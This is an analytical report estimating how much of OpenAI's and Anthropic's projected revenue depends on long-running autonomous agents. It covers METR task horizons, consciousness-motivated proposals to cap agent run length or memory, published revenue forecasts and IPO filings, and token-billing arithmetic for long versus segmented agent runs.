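# How much projected AI revenue depends on long-running autonomous agents

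## What long-horizon agents are and what a cap would limit

A long-horizon agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that pursues one goal for hours or days with little human direction. AI companies already sell early versions, and they and their investors expect such agents to bring in much of the industry's future revenue. Some proposals to avoid creating sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel, would limit this kind of agency. How much revenue a limit would cost depends on how much comes from agents that have to work unbroken for days rather than from short jobs. Estimating that share first requires specifying what "long" means, because people use the word for at least four different things.

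### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and returns text in an exchange known as a model call. It processes the text in tokens, small units that are often a word or part of one. Developers pay by the token for both the text they send and the text they receive, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. The model retains nothing from a call, because its weights (the numbers fixed by training) don't change. If the next call is to build on the last one, software has to send the earlier text again.

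An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until it stops. The software around the model, called a scaffold, sends it the goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command that runs a program. The model replies with an action. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the agents in its tests work through many steps, up to a limit on tokens and time. Evaluators routinely set such limits on how long an agent may run.

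On a long job, the text outgrows the context window. The scaffold then usually has the model write a summary and opens a new window with the summary in it. Other software may restart the agent after a crash or on a schedule. Even an agent that works for thirty hours is a chain of short model calls, joined into one piece of work by the text that the software passes from each call to the next.

A run is one continuous stretch of agent work between two human instructions, and run length is the clock time it takes. Carried state is whatever passes from one run to the next: notes, files, stored memories, or changed weights if the model keeps learning from its own experience after release (continual learning). A hand-off is the point at which a run ends and a person, or an agent in another run, checks the work and takes it over. For the estimate, a restart without a person counts as a new run only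 if the new agent begins with an empty context window and has to continue the job from what the last one left in writing. If a script stops an agent every hour and starts another with the full transcript of the first, that counts as the same run.

### Four things that people call "long horizon"

Suppose a company wants to move its billing program from an outdated software framework to a current one. The program has sixty modules that call one another, and the move would take a skilled engineer a forty-hour week, so the task is long in human time.

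One agent could do the whole migration in a single run. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At four times the engineer's speed, the migration would take ten hours, which is a long run measured by the clock rather than by the time a person would need. During the run, the agent might also build up a memory of which fixes failed and why, and keep it for the next project. It would hold one goal throughout, choosing every smaller step to finish the migration. A unified long-horizon agent is one that keeps a single goal and its own working state throughout a long stretch of work.

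The same migration can be done without a long run, a lasting agent memory or an agent that holds the overall goal. An engineer lists the modules in a sensible order. An agent starts with an empty context, reads the list and a page of conventions, converts one module, runs the tests and stops after about ten minutes. If it has made a decision that later modules must follow, it adds the decision to the page. Then another agent starts. After sixty runs, the agents have finished a project that would take a person a week. The code, the list and the page carry over between runs, but a human engineer or another company's model could have picked them up just as easily. The example doesn't show whether work divided this way turns out as well as one long run, which is an empirical question.

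| Sense of "long horizon" | Migration by one unified agent | Migration in short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Task long in human time | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Long run | 10 hours | About 10 minutes each |
| Long-lived memory | The agent's own record of the work | Project files only |
| One goal kept throughout | Yes | No, one module per run |

A big project may not contain any long tasks. METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem, and understanding that problem requires knowing what has already failed. Real migrations probably include both kinds of work.

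Measures of run length and task difficulty also differ in practice. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that its model Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours on a workplace chat app. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the leading model on METR's measure at about that time was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at roughly six hours of human work. The two figures are compatible because the first is the clock time of a single success that Anthropic chose to publicise, while the second is an average level of difficulty over a fixed set of tasks.

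### METR's task horizon

Much of the public discussion of long-horizon agents uses that second number, the task horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR researchers proposed the 50% version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Agents then attempt every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts agents' success from human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

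If H is the 50% horizon, t is the time a human takes to do a task and p is the chance of success, then the odds p/(1 − p) equal (H/t)^b. The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In the 2025 paper, frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it (METR, 2026). By April, Lee (2026) had reported a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert. At 80% success, the figure is 4 hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in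 AI are Wrong*.

When METR added the Mythos entry to its page, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Lee explains that the method needs some tasks that a model fails, because otherwise nothing constrains the upper end of the estimate. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to statistical choices. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

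Taken at face value, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% imply that b is about 1, so the odds of success are H/t. A forty-hour migration, attempted as one task, would then succeed about 29% of the time. This is only an illustration, since it extends the curve well past the point where METR trusts it. Even for tasks as long as the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

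Newer evidence mostly changes how capability is measured. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR tested it on five tasks chosen for AI research, including a constrained version of a popular competition called the NanoGPT Speedrun (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations on 20 November, and its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none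 of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those from a year before.

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index of model capability to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam reproduces Todd's chart to criticise it. He objects that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while paid work often doesn't meet either condition. For a question about revenue, this objection matters more than the exact number of hours.

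OpenAI and Google have published figures from their own staff's work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated unaided success on research tasks of two to four human hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks that take a human somewhere near two hours, compared with sixteen hours or more on METR's suite. For 80% success, Naam estimates a task length of about nine minutes for Google and sixteen minutes for OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Some of the gap exists because METR's human times come from people who are new to the problem. Someone who knows the project can be much quicker, by a factor that Naam says people have put as high as ten. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since METR itself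 found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a grader judges the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

Critics also have smaller complaints about the scale. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

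None of these numbers measures how long customers leave an agent running. All the revenue from a model with a 16-hour horizon could come from ten-minute sessions.

### Why anyone would limit agency

The case for a cap comes from attempts to judge whether an AI system could be conscious. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues reviewed the leading scientific theories of consciousness and drew from them fourteen "indicator properties" to look for in AI systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that they took functionalism, roughly the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, as a working hypothesis. The exercise needs some such assumption, but those who tie consciousness to living tissue reject functionalism.

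One of the fourteen indicators is agency, which *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) quotes as "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals", especially where the system responds flexibly to competing goals. The embodiment indicator requires the system to model how its outputs affect its inputs and to use that model in perception or control, but it doesn't require a physical body. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long et al., 2024) includes both in its own list and calls the first "minimal agency". It adds that, on some views, the building blocks of consciousness could arise as a side effect of other capacities, including robust agency. A tool loop at least resembles what these indicators describe, since the agent acts, sees the result and adjusts.

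How much a limit on agency would achieve depends on whether agency is necessary for consciousness or only evidence of it. If agency is necessary, a system without it cannot be conscious, but if it is only evidence, removing it makes consciousness less likely by an amount nobody can state with much confidence. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes the survey by Butlin and colleagues to suggest that agency is necessary, because most of the theories they considered refer to it in some way. That inference seems too quick, because the theories require different kinds of agency, some much stronger than others, and a feature can appear in most theories without being a requirement of the true one.

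A cap on length in particular faces a further difficulty because the agency indicator does not include duration. An agent that spends five minutes fixing a bug meets it about as well as one that spends five days. The reason to single out long-running agents has to come from elsewhere, most likely from the idea of a unified agent. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's list of things that consciousness might require and that standard language models are said to lack. The list includes self-models and unified agency, along with biology, senses and several kinds of internal processing. An agent with one goal and its own accumulated memory looks more like it has a single point of view or set of aims than a model that answers thousands of unrelated requests, each from an empty context.

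Persistent memory is not one of the fourteen indicators. The argument for limiting it relies on the inference that a lasting self would plausibly need memory, and a sceptic could fairly reply that a person with severe amnesia is still conscious. This makes it weaker than the argument about agency, though "learning from feedback" gives it some support where an agent's experience changes its weights.

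No indicator shows sentience by itself. The 2023 list gives properties that make a system more likely to be conscious, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a Bayesian approach in which each indicator shifts that probability. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* goes further and argues that we should remain undecided even about a system with every marker on the list. A cap is therefore a precaution against possible sentience. This uncertainty makes its cost more important, because many governments and companies might accept a small loss of industry income on such grounds, but few would accept a large one.

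### The time cap and the state cap

A horizon cap is a rule that limits run length or what may pass between runs. The name is slightly misleading, since neither limit restricts the task horizon. A company under a cap could keep training models to solve harder and harder problems.

A time cap limits how long an agent can run, and might require a hand-off after at most eight hours of work. A fixed cap gets looser as agents get faster, unless regulators keep lowering it. At four times human speed, an agent does 32 hours of an engineer's work in eight hours, so the forty-hour migration would need one hand-off. At ten times human speed, it does 80 hours of that work in the same time, and the migration fits within the limit.

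A state cap limits what may pass from one run to the next. The mildest version would forbid only changes to the weights, which rules out continual learning. A stricter version would also forbid memories that an agent stores for its own later use, but would allow notes and files that a person can read. The strictest would allow only finished work. The middle version is the hardest to enforce, because a long enough notes file can serve as a memory. In the migration, this version would allow the page of conventions but probably should not allow a complete record of the agent's reasoning.

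To rule out the unified long-horizon agent, a regulator would need both a time cap and a state cap. With only a time cap, an agent could stop every evening and resume in the morning with its goal and all its memories intact, and with only a state cap, a single run could last a month without needing to pass anything to a successor. Segmented work, such as the sixty short runs, would remain legal under every version except perhaps the strictest state cap, which would forbid even the page of conventions.

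The cost of a cap is the revenue that AI companies would earn without it, minus the revenue they would still earn with it, plus the cost of the extra hand-offs. Only part of the revenue that companies project comes from agents, and only part of that comes from runs that would exceed the time limit or depend on forbidden state. Some of the customers for those runs would accept a series of shorter ones instead. Someone who expects agents to replace whole remote workers will think more of the revenue requires long runs than someone who expects agents to remain tools. The estimate should measure how much of the projected revenue customers would withhold if they could buy the same models, with the same skills, but no agent that kept its own goal and memory past the cap.

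## Finding the agent share in published revenue projections

Estimating what a cap would cost requires a revenue projection, preferably one that separates agents from everything else. OpenAI made such a projection in early 2025. It has revised the numbers several times since, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what a split looks like and how easy it is to misread.

### OpenAI's plan of early 2025

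OpenAI expected annual revenue of $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*, which draws on press reports of internal documents. OpenAI divided the forecast up to 2029 into four lines. One is the API, which covers sales to businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software. Another is new products, which are largely ways to earn money from people who use ChatGPT for free.

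| Year | ChatGPT subscriptions | API | Agents | New products | Total | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $8bn | $2bn | $3bn | – | $13bn | 23% |
| 2026 | $14bn | $5bn | $6bn | $4bn | $29bn | 21% |
| 2027 | $24bn | $12bn | $10bn | $8bn | $54bn | 19% |
| 2028 | $38bn | $20bn | $18bn | $10bn | $86bn | 21% |
| 2029 | $50bn | $22bn | $28bn | $25bn | $125bn | 22% |

The last column, agent revenue divided by total revenue, barely changes because OpenAI expected agent revenue to grow about ninefold in four years and the rest of the business to grow slightly faster. Of the $112 billion in annual revenue that it hoped to add between 2025 and 2029, agents accounted for $25 billion and ordinary subscriptions for $42 billion.

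OpenAI used "agents" to mean products like Operator, which carried out tasks on websites for a user. It reportedly planned to charge between $2,000 and $20,000 a month for each agent. At those prices, $28 billion a year would require between 117,000 and 1.2 million paid agents. The upper price is closer to a salary than to a software subscription, so OpenAI presumably expected an agent at that price to do a good part of a person's job. We can't tell from the price whether the agent would do that job in one long run or in hundreds of short ones.

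The $3 billion for 2025 is also a questionable measure of what ordinary customers wanted to buy. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was planning to put $3 billion a year into OpenAI's agent products. The match may be a coincidence, but if OpenAI meant to book that money as sales, a single partner would have supplied all the projected agent revenue in the first year.

### How the agent line shrank

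In autumn 2025, OpenAI cut its forecast for agent products by $26 billion and its API forecast by $5 billion, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*. The API cut covers five years, and the agent cut presumably covers the same period. The early plan had $65 billion coming from agents between 2025 and 2029, so the revision would remove 40% of it. The remaining $39 billion is about 13% of the revenue in the original plan for those years, and slightly less of the revised total, which was higher. (If the whole $26 billion came off 2029 alone, the agent line would almost vanish, but this seems the less natural reading.)

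EMARKETER suggests two explanations for the cut, and they have very different implications for a cap. The products may not have been meeting expectations, or OpenAI might build agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately, which would move the money to the subscription line without any loss to OpenAI. The rest of the revision fits the second explanation fairly well. Aigazine, a minor outlet, reports that OpenAI raised its 2030 forecast from $174 billion to about $200 billion at around the same time, mainly because of subscriptions. But a company can sell more subscriptions than it expected and fewer agents, so both explanations could be partly true.

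By February 2026, OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 had passed $280 billion (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives the breakdown, with no line for agents. The Information, which first reported the revision, attributed the extra revenue to subscriptions, AI models and newer businesses "such as advertising and hardware".

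Advertising had become the largest new item by far. In November 2025, OpenAI expected about 20% of its revenue to come from new shopping and advertising products, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*. A few months later it was forecasting $102 billion from advertising in 2030, out of $284 billion in revenue, as Martin Peers wrote in The Information. The plan, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Disputes Growth Worries Amid Subscription Changes*, was to make money by showing advertisements to a larger audience. OpenAI expected ChatGPT Go, its cheap subscription, to reach 112 million subscribers during 2026, while the standard Plus plan fell by 80% to about 9 million.

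Together, these figures give a rough picture of where agent revenue might be. Most of the advertising revenue must be in the consumer line, because no other line is large enough to include it.

| OpenAI's 2030 forecast, early 2026 | Revenue | Share | Room for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer, advertising | $102bn | 36% | Little |
| Consumer, everything else | $48bn | 17% | Some |
| ChatGPT for businesses | $70bn | 25% | A lot |
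| API | $47.5bn | 17% | A lot |
| Hardware and other new products | $15bn | 5% | Unclear |

An advertisement earns money when someone sees it or buys something, and neither requires an agent to work for days. A shopping agent that compares prices and places an order should finish within minutes. If all revenue from businesses and developers came from agents, the agent share would be 42%, and if all consumer subscription revenue did too, it would be 59%. These are upper limits for agents of every kind, including those that run for thirty seconds, and the real share is surely lower.

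The latest forecast is higher again, with OpenAI expecting revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) traces the numbers to a July investor presentation. Over the five years, OpenAI expects to take in $840 billion in revenue and spend $856 billion on computing power.

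The figures reported in July give only total revenue. The mix has probably shifted towards agents since the early-2026 plan, in which consumers provided just over half of 2030 revenue. In November 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that most of its revenue already came from businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). If businesses continue to provide most of the revenue, the 42% ceiling is too low. A prospectus might show the breakdown, but OpenAI filed for its listing confidentially in June and doesn't intend to go public before 2027.

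### Agent products with short runs

Even an accurate agent line would not show how much revenue a cap puts at risk, because companies call a product an agent whether it works for a minute or a day. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for automating high-volume tasks such as invoice processing and data entry. A company processing a million invoices may run up a large bill even if no run lasts more than about a minute. In November OpenAI introduced tools that let businesses deploy agents to talk to prospective customers, and those conversations are probably short too.

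ChatGPT Work is harder to classify. OpenAI announced it in July as an agent for longer activities, according to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026). It can do research, work with a user's files and applications, and produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. "Longer" here means longer than answering a chat question. An agent might take ten minutes or several hours to prepare a presentation, depending on how much research it needs, and most time caps would allow either.

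Companies can also record revenue from long runs under other labels. If a software company uses OpenAI's API to build an agent that works all weekend, OpenAI records the income as API revenue. If an engineer with a ChatGPT subscription leaves Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running overnight, the income counts as subscription revenue. An agent revenue line therefore includes short work that a cap would not affect and omits long work that it would stop. There is no particular reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

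### Anthropic's $40 trillion market

Anthropic has based its case to investors on how much work AI could do. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and it filed an amended version on 2 November. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) quotes the filing's central claim that knowledge workers' output was worth more than $40 trillion worldwide in 2025. For comparison, Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts world GDP at $118 trillion.

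Investors would call the $40 trillion a total addressable market, the revenue a company would earn if it captured all the demand for what it sells. Anthropic didn't use the term for this figure. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*, a Wall Street Journal article, compares several ways to calculate this kind of market. Snowflake, a data company, multiplies the number of possible customers by what each might spend. Airbnb measures what people spend on travel stays and experiences from any seller. Anthropic went further and counted the economic value of the work itself, most of which no software company has sold.

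The article also warns that an addressable market isn't a sales forecast. The size of the market doesn't show what share of it a company will win, so the forecast depends entirely on the percentage someone picks. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, comes to about $68 billion, or 0.17% of $40 trillion. If that share rose to 0.3%, Anthropic would take in $120 billion a year, and at 1% it would take in $400 billion, more than OpenAI projects for 2030.

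We also can't infer much about long runs from the $40 trillion figure. In the sentence that Cabot Wealth quotes, Anthropic described its near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers "meaningfully more productive", which a tool that drafts a contract clause in two minutes does. The argument that AI will replace these workers, and that their salaries will become AI revenue, is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

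Anthropic also cited an estimate by the market research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion by 2031, and said the true impact could be greater. This figure is a running total, unlike the $40 trillion, which is for one year. Economic impact also normally includes the gains of customers and their suppliers, so only part of it would reach an AI company as revenue.

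Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter publisher, used the customer case studies in the filing to judge how much of the knowledge-work market Anthropic was reaching. It found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and the life sciences, and poor elsewhere. Because a company picks its own case studies, the weak ones are more informative than the strong ones. They suggest that revenue is for now concentrated in a few kinds of work, most prominently coding.

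### What the computing commitments imply

Anthropic's contracts are probably better evidence of what it expects than its estimate of the market, because it has to pay for them. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Cabot Wealth reports that the commitments run to 2045 and that nearly $450 billion is due by the end of 2030.

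$450 billion spread over the four and a quarter years from the end of September 2026 is about $106 billion a year. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The payments due in the next 12 months are about four times its recent spending and roughly equal to its current pace of revenue. Anthropic can cover a shortfall for some time, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and has raised more since. But it probably would not have signed these contracts without expecting revenue well above $100 billion a year by the end of the decade.

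This gives a rough floor for Anthropic's own expectations but no information about agents, because the same chips can be used to answer a ten-second question, run an agent for ten days or train the next model.

Revenue may depend on long-running agents in a way that no product line shows, because AI companies could use them to develop the next model. Mowshowitz, a blogger who went through the filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If agents inside Anthropic ran experiments for days and brought forward a better model by six months, customers who used that model only for short chats would be paying indirectly for those long runs. A cap on agents would affect this revenue only if it covered internal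 research as well as the agents that companies sell.

### What investors have paid for

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The Tech Portal calculates that this price valued the company at $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which adds shares promised to employees and others. Trading opened at $111.50, which gave the headline figure of $2 trillion, and the price fell to around $99 later that day, according to *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026). Over the following two weeks, the shares fell below $83 at one point and then recovered to 45% above that price.

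A $2 trillion valuation is about 29 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who buy at that price need revenue to grow several times over, but the growth could come from any product. Gavin Ezekowitz, the chief investment officer of BFA Global Investors, told Moran that the market may be moving to a phase where value depends on "the outcomes from all that compute", and he expects Anthropic to take a large share of the opportunity. His comments are as consistent with revenue from a very good chatbot as with revenue from long-horizon agents.

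Analysts disagree widely about what the shares are worth. The Tech Portal reports a fair value of $92 a share from the research firm Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research. As recently as June, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, a note for Morningstar's subsidiary PitchBook, what the prospectus must show to justify a $965 billion valuation. Lukas Muehlbauer of IPOX told The Korea Times that some of the demand for shares might come from investors afraid of missing out. If he is right, the valuation is even weaker evidence of what customers will buy.

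Some of the largest backers also earn money from Anthropic's spending. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or provide computing, put $26 billion into a private sale of shares alongside the listing. Google, which Alphabet owns, and Amazon each have stakes worth more than $100 billion and large computing contracts with Anthropic. A chip maker can profit from the investment even if Anthropic's revenue disappoints, as long as Anthropic keeps buying chips. These investments are a sign of confidence, but they shouldn't count as independent forecasts of demand for agents.

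### Run-rate and booked revenue

Projections usually refer to booked revenue, the amount a company records in its accounts for a year. News reports on a company's current performance often use run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year. The two figures can differ greatly if the company is growing quickly.

OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. This figure was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI booked $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion at an annual rate, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Annualised revenue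 is higher because it reflects the end of the quarter, while booked revenue includes the slower weeks at the start. This also explains how annualised revenue could grow 70% during the quarter, as Brockman said, while booked revenue grew by less than 50%.

OpenAI's 2026 revenue will probably be close to July's forecast of $36 billion, even though the $50 billion figure is much higher. Second-quarter revenue must have been close to $7 billion. If first-quarter revenue was similar and the fourth quarter continues at the November pace, OpenAI will book about $36 billion for the year.

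OpenAI forecast $2.4 billion of advertising revenue for 2026. The Journal reports that the business recently reached $3 billion on an annualised basis, but OpenAI only began testing advertisements in February. If sales climbed steadily from nothing to the current pace, the total for the year would be about $1.5 billion, well short of the forecast.

Large one-off agent projects could distort the run-rate. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on model usage in September to replace an old computer system, and the job is then finished. Multiplying that month's usage by twelve would count the bank as a $12 million customer. Subscriptions cause less of this problem, because most subscribers pay again the next month. A run-rate that includes a lot of one-off agent work is a less reliable guide to the following year, although steady demand from other customers could offset this.

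OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue in different ways, according to The Straits Times, so comparing their figures requires care, and adding them together would give a misleading industry total.

### Whether the forecasts are only guesses

Peers, in The Information, recommended that OpenAI stop giving investors long-range forecasts, arguing that nobody could take a revenue figure for 2030 seriously. He recalled that Jim Chanos, an investment analyst known for his scepticism, had suggested in February that the projections were perhaps "just guesses". Peers's main example was the advertising forecast, in which OpenAI predicted revenue of $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030 from a business that was a few months old.

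The projected total for 2030 rose from $174 billion to $350 billion in about a year and a half. This gives the sceptics some support, because a forecast that doubles so quickly was not very informative in the first place.

The best reason to take these projections seriously is that the companies' near-term forecasts have held up so far. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, against $13 billion in its early plan, and it seems likely to exceed the $29 billion in that plan for 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. OpenAI is on course to grow by about 175% in 2026, and would then have to grow by about 77% a year for four years to reach $350 billion in 2030.

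But growth can slow abruptly. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed in October and November, and the November figure was nearly 20% below its internal target, in large part because customers were unimpressed by its latest model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though even that rate would more than quadruple revenue in a year. It's hard to know how much weight to put on OpenAI's two slow months, particularly when its previous model had sold well.

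OpenAI's accuracy on total revenue, though, is little reason to trust its forecasts of the agent share. It predicted its total revenue for 2025 to within about 1%, but in the same year it cut its agent forecast by $26 billion. Within months of that cut, advertising went from being part of a category that made up 20% of projected revenue to more than a third of the 2030 total. OpenAI seems to be much better at predicting next year's revenue than at predicting which products will bring it in five years from now. The 22% from early 2025 is best treated as a past OpenAI forecast, and a current estimate has to start from what customers are paying for today.

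## Tracing how agent work is billed

What a customer pays for an agent's work depends mostly on how much text the model reads and writes, and very little on how long the agent runs. Anthropic publishes prices for both, so we can trace how one task is billed from start to finish and see what would change if a cap split it into shorter runs.

### From instruction to invoice

Suppose a software company asks an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to find and fix a bug. *Pricing* lists the model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Input includes the instruction, the tool descriptions, the files and the results of each command. The scaffold resends all the earlier text at every step, so the customer pays for it repeatedly.

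Prompt caching makes this repetition much cheaper. Anthropic's servers keep text they have already processed, and when the next call begins with the same text, the customer pays $0.20 per million tokens for that part, a twentieth of the normal price. Storing the text costs more than ordinary input, at $5 per million tokens for five minutes or $8 for an hour.

A customer can run the scaffold on its own computers or pay Anthropic to host the agent through its Claude Managed Agents service. Hosting adds $0.08 for each hour the agent runs, not counting time it spends waiting for a person to reply. An agent that worked every hour of the year would cost about $700 in hosting fees, which is trivial next to the cost of its tokens. Each web search adds a cent.

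In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, or about $0.43 if most of the input comes from the cache. The session fee is a noticeable part of that bill only because the session uses so few tokens. An agent that takes a hundred steps in an hour can easily process millions of input tokens.

How much of these charges a customer pays depends on their plan. A developer who uses the API pays all of them. A company on Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan pays at least $20 a month for each user, plus the API price for whatever those users' agents consume, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Someone on the $20 Pro plan or a $100 or $200 Max plan pays nothing extra for the task until they reach the plan's usage limit. The same bug fix can therefore add several dollars to Anthropic's revenue or add nothing,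 depending on the plan.

Long and short runs may also look identical on the final invoice. When customers buy through Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic converts tokens and session time into units worth one cent each, and the Amazon bill shows a single line for all of them.

### One long run and five short ones

Say the bug fix takes 100 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the text that the scaffold sends. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first call, 4,000 on the second, and 200,000 on the last. The total is 10.1 million tokens, which cost $40.40 without caching. In general, if each of n steps adds d tokens, the model reads d × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the number of tokens read.

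Five agents that each start with an empty context and do 20 steps read only 2.1 million tokens in total, which costs $8.40. On this basis, a cap that forced customers to use short runs would seem to cut revenue from the task by about four-fifths.

Caching removes most of that difference. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step and the rest are tool results, output costs $1.00 in both cases. With caching, each step stores its 2,000 new tokens at $5 per million and reads all earlier ones at $0.20 per million.

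| Cost at Opus 5.5 list prices | One run of 100 steps | Five runs of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input without caching | $40.40 | $8.40 |
| Output | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| **Total without caching** | **$41.40** | **$9.40** |
| Storing new input in the cache | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Reading earlier input from the cache | $1.98 | $0.38 |
| Output | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| **Total with caching** | **$3.98** | **$2.38** |
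| Total with hand-off notes | $3.98 | $2.68 |
| Total with notes and ten extra steps in each later run | $3.98 | $3.90 |

Caching cuts the gap from $32 to $1.60. The short runs also need a way to pass on findings. If each of the first four agents writes a 2,000-token note for the next, the notes add about $0.30, including the cost of reading them at every later step.

A new agent will probably also have to read some files that the previous agent already read. Five extra steps in each of the four later runs would bring the bill to $3.27, and ten would bring it to $3.90, almost the same as for the single long run. The session fee adds little to either bill. If 100 steps take an hour, the fee is 8 cents for the long run and 11 cents for the short runs with 40 extra steps.

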